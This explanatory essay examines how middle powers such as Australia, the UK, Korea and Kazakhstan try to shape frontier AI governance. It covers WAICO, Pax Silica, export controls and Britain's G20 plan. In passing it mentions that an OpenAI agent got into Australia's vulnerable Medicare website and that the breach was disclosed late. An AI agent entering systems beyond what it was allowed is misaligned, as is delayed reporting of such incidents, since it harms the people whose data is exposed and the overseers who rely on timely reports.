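Leicht thinks criminals may use AI against rich countries whose governments are poorly prepared, so those governments should invest in defences. He also thinks automation may move income from local workers to American companies that a middle power cannot easily tax, and that uneven access to powerful AI could set off wars. In his view, middle powers might eventually influence AI development if they first become stronger by pursuing their own interests.

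The Medicare breach supports part of this argument. Australia could have repaired the vulnerable website without anyone's permission, and doing so might have kept OpenAI's agent out. But better security would not have made OpenAI disclose the breach sooner. Australia needs a rule that applies to foreign companies to get faster disclosure, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome one. Leicht's pessimism therefore seems more justified for rules about whether a company may build or release a model than for rules about reporting incidents.

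### The case for acting together

Even supporters of coordination accept part of Leicht's argument. In March 2026, the British foreign policy institute Chatham House described coordination as "close to impossible" under current conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage first. It advised governments and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to reach an agreement afterwards.

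This is close to the argument for the UN red lines, and Leicht's objection applies to both. The disagreement is about whether a crisis would make Washington more willing to accept limits that other countries had helped to write. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Australia promised much stronger rules after the Medicare breach, as the crisis theory predicts. But in September, leading American developers made new safety promises to President Trump, and no middle power took part.

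Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (August 2026) proposes cooperation that doesn't need American or Chinese consent. It discusses the "Dialogue of Dialogues", an idea from a UN meeting in Geneva in July for linking the many efforts to govern AI. Small groups of countries could share computing power or agree on standards, such as those for watermarking and detecting deepfakes. With common evaluation methods, a developer could show that it complied with several countries' rules without paying for separate certification in each.

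At the Geneva meeting, Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on terms, risk categories, documentation, ways to report incidents, and methods for testing models in several languages. Chatham House acknowledges that none of this would bind the United States or China. A common reporting form would help Australia and Canada compare incidents, but developers hold the information, so each country would still need a way to make them fill it in.

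Other supporters of coordination want to protect middle powers' freedom to choose. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that middle powers together can keep "meaningful technological agency". Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) makes a similar argument, based on earlier cyber crises in which countries did better by working together.

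Leicht also wants middle powers to have a collective strategy, so he does not appear to object to shared computing or joint cyber defence. He does object to coordination meant to constrain foreign developers. Supporters of such coordination have a plan for after a crisis, but they have no example of middle powers forcing a frontier developer to delay or withdraw a model.

### A seat at the table first

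Many developing countries complain instead that others write the rules before inviting them. The leaders' text in Seoul, for instance, apparently went only to the countries that had attended the small testing session at Bletchley. Small coalitions could repeat this, since whoever starts one chooses the other members.

In 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in which countries could have a seat regardless of their economic weight, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards.

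WAICO offers practical help as well as representation. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries. This training may matter more to many governments than a clause on frontier risk. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that middle-income countries could be stuck in lower-value roles such as hosting data centres.

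The complaint is fair, and it reveals a weakness in Leicht's advice. A government needs trained officials and some computing power before it can manage AI well at home, and poorer countries may get these only through international cooperation. But membership does not guarantee influence. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that most of WAICO's members have limited technical capabilities and asks whether they will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. WAICO is based in Shanghai and was still settling its leadership and governance when it launched.

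### Access to restricted models

For most of the period since Bletchley, governments seeking access worried mainly about chips. Access to models became a concern too in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It limited the model to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

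One foreign government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, certainly tested the model. It found that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Liz Kendall, the minister responsible for the institute, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work. This suggests they had not been able to do the same tests themselves, although it is unclear which other governments or foreign companies received the model.

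Summit signatures do not explain the UK's access. Australia, Korea and Singapore had endorsed all the main summit texts, including the Paris statement that the UK refused to sign. The UK had an institute with experienced testers and agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, which was more useful to developers than a signature. The summits may have helped indirectly, because the UK launched the institute at the Bletchley summit. A country that wants similar access would probably gain more from hiring testers than from signing another declaration.

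Even the UK's position depended on the American government. On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic received an American export-control order covering that model and Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to block every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans.

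The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Chip licences usually concern a shipment and its buyer, but this order concerned the nationality of each person using a model, so a company in London could lose a service overnight without importing anything.

The reported terms made no exception for allies, for countries that had signed safety texts, or for members of Pax Silica, an American supply-chain group. Gulf News' *Pax Silica* (2026), however, had described preferred access to frontier AI as a benefit of joining the group. Membership is also not necessary for getting chips, since Saudi Arabia obtained a large licence while outside the group.

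The restriction did not shut British evaluators out permanently. In December, the UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

Thirteen days after the June order, 35 countries signed a Pax Silica declaration on AI opportunity in Washington. The signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* uses gentler terms, referring to innovation, trust and secure supply chains.

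Diplomats had probably planned the declaration before the order, so the dates do not show that countries signed out of fear of losing access. But the declaration's content matters to anyone who sees signing as a way to get American technology, because the United States was asking its partners for lighter regulation, as it had asked India in February. A government that complied would find it harder to impose safety duties on American developers.

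In advice to middle powers that side with one superpower, Chatham House warns that "Alignment is not a hedge". It recommends written agreements that guarantee access and specify when the supplier may suspend it. It also advises governments to keep enough expertise to evaluate foreign systems and to plan how they would leave the arrangement. This is sensible, but a guarantee from a company would not have helped in June, because the company's government imposed the restriction.

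Forethought, a research organisation, would go further. It proposes that middle powers stop sending AI chips to the United States and be willing to turn to China if Washington withholds frontier models they need for national security. In the plan's second stage, middle powers would use their leverage to make sure that a future superintelligent system would refuse to help either superpower disempower them.

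Leicht agrees that countries important to chip production have real leverage but says that using it would be "economically suicidal". A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. If several suppliers made the threat together, it might still make Washington cautious, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal for better access.

### Joining American and Chinese groups

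Few governments have joined groups led by both superpowers, though those unsure which will remain a reliable supplier might want to. The table compares Pax Silica's membership in June 2026, the signatories of its San Francisco Declaration in November, and WAICO's members after its launch in July.

| Country | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Yes | Yes | No |
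| Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Not on the published list of nine | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Not on the published list of nine | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Not on the published list of nine | Yes |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa | No | Not on the published list of nine | Yes |

The Pax Silica column draws on The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and the WAICO column uses SESEC's list of 37 members. Kazakhstan is the only country on both lists.

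The San Francisco Declaration is the supply-chain accord that the Financial Times reported in November. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, lists nine signatories: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, the UK, Korea, India, Qatar and the UAE. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) counts ten, so the first list may be missing one. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

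The signatories agreed to identify infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference and coordinate its protection. They also promised to better protect AI technologies that could give another country a military or intelligence advantage. These are security commitments, and the published account contains nothing about testing models for dangerous capabilities.

Kazakhstan's membership in both groups fits the access motive. The country can seek American investment and Chinese training at the same time, and neither group appears to require costly safety measures. Concern about frontier risk would not explain the choice as well, because neither group works mainly on controlling such risks.

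One country is weak evidence of a general strategy. WAICO claims to be open to any state, but the United States invites countries into Pax Silica, as it did India. A government may therefore be outside Pax Silica because it was not invited, not because it chose China. The overlap may also be small because countries expect Washington to object to dual membership.

Countries also keep their options open in looser ways that these lists don't show. India and the UAE belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China. Kenya joined WAICO but was also a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, alongside the United States. Saudi Arabia joined neither of the two main groups, yet it buys American chips and attracts Chinese investment. In January, the American official Jacob Helberg told reporters he had held initial talks with Riyadh, but that the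 two countries already had a substantial AI deal, according to Gulf News' *Major move*.

A country can also avoid choosing by signing only texts that both superpowers support, such as the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations.

### What middle powers have changed

Middle powers have clearly influenced international texts when they hosted the meeting. Korea widened the Seoul agenda beyond safety, and India left the word "safety" out of the New Delhi declaration, but neither host secured a new obligation for frontier developers.

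Countries can also influence the technical details without hosting a summit, as Singapore did in the Network's joint tests. Costa Rica's proposal in Geneva shows that even a small country can get an idea discussed, though governments still have to adopt it.

Changes in developers' conduct are harder to find. The companies that made promises in New Delhi have not yet shown that India changed how they test. OpenAI says it has learned to give notice of incidents earlier, but it learned this from the Medicare breach rather than from a signed commitment. Whether it will give earlier notice won't be clear until the next incident.

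The EU has the strongest claim to influence, because its AI Act requires developers to test their models and even Leicht accepts that the safety chapter of its code is effective. But the EU has a much larger market than Korea or Australia, and its influence comes from a binding law, so its example does not show that a smaller country can change a developer's behaviour by endorsing a declaration.

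### Britain's plan for the G20

The UK will try to get an agreement on AI during its 2027 G20 presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he wanted common global principles and standards to provide the transparency and access needed to prepare for AI risks, as reported in B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

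The plan became more specific on 30 November. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reported that Britain is proposing a "Manchester Compact", which would cover people's ability to intervene in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The outline does not yet settle whether the Compact would give governments notification deadlines or access to models before release. Those two provisions would address two weaknesses of the summit texts.

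Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (August 2026) argues that the UK should encourage the growing interest in cooperation among middle powers. It lists the UK's advantages, including its safety researchers, Commonwealth ties, membership of Pax Silica and contacts in both Washington and Beijing.

Britain has not yet imposed on itself the rules it wants others to accept. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

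There is a reasonable case for this order. Developers can move work or delay releases in one country more easily than across the whole G20, so common rules would be harder to avoid. But a British law would give other governments a text to copy and show that the British government was willing to accept some of the burden. It would also remain in force if the G20 talks failed.

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Eight of the countries were on the June list of Pax Silica members, and five belong to WAICO. The G20 therefore includes members of both groups, unlike most of the coalitions that Chatham House proposes. This makes it a good place to seek broad agreement, but makes strict rules hard to get.

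Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control over AI but needs both the United States and China to take part. Signing the San Francisco Declaration may reassure Washington, but it also commits Britain to protecting technology from China, which could make Beijing doubt that Britain is an honest broker. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, neither of which required signatories to accept independent checks. To keep both countries in the Manchester Compact, Burnham may have to weaken the provisions that would make it different from those declarations.
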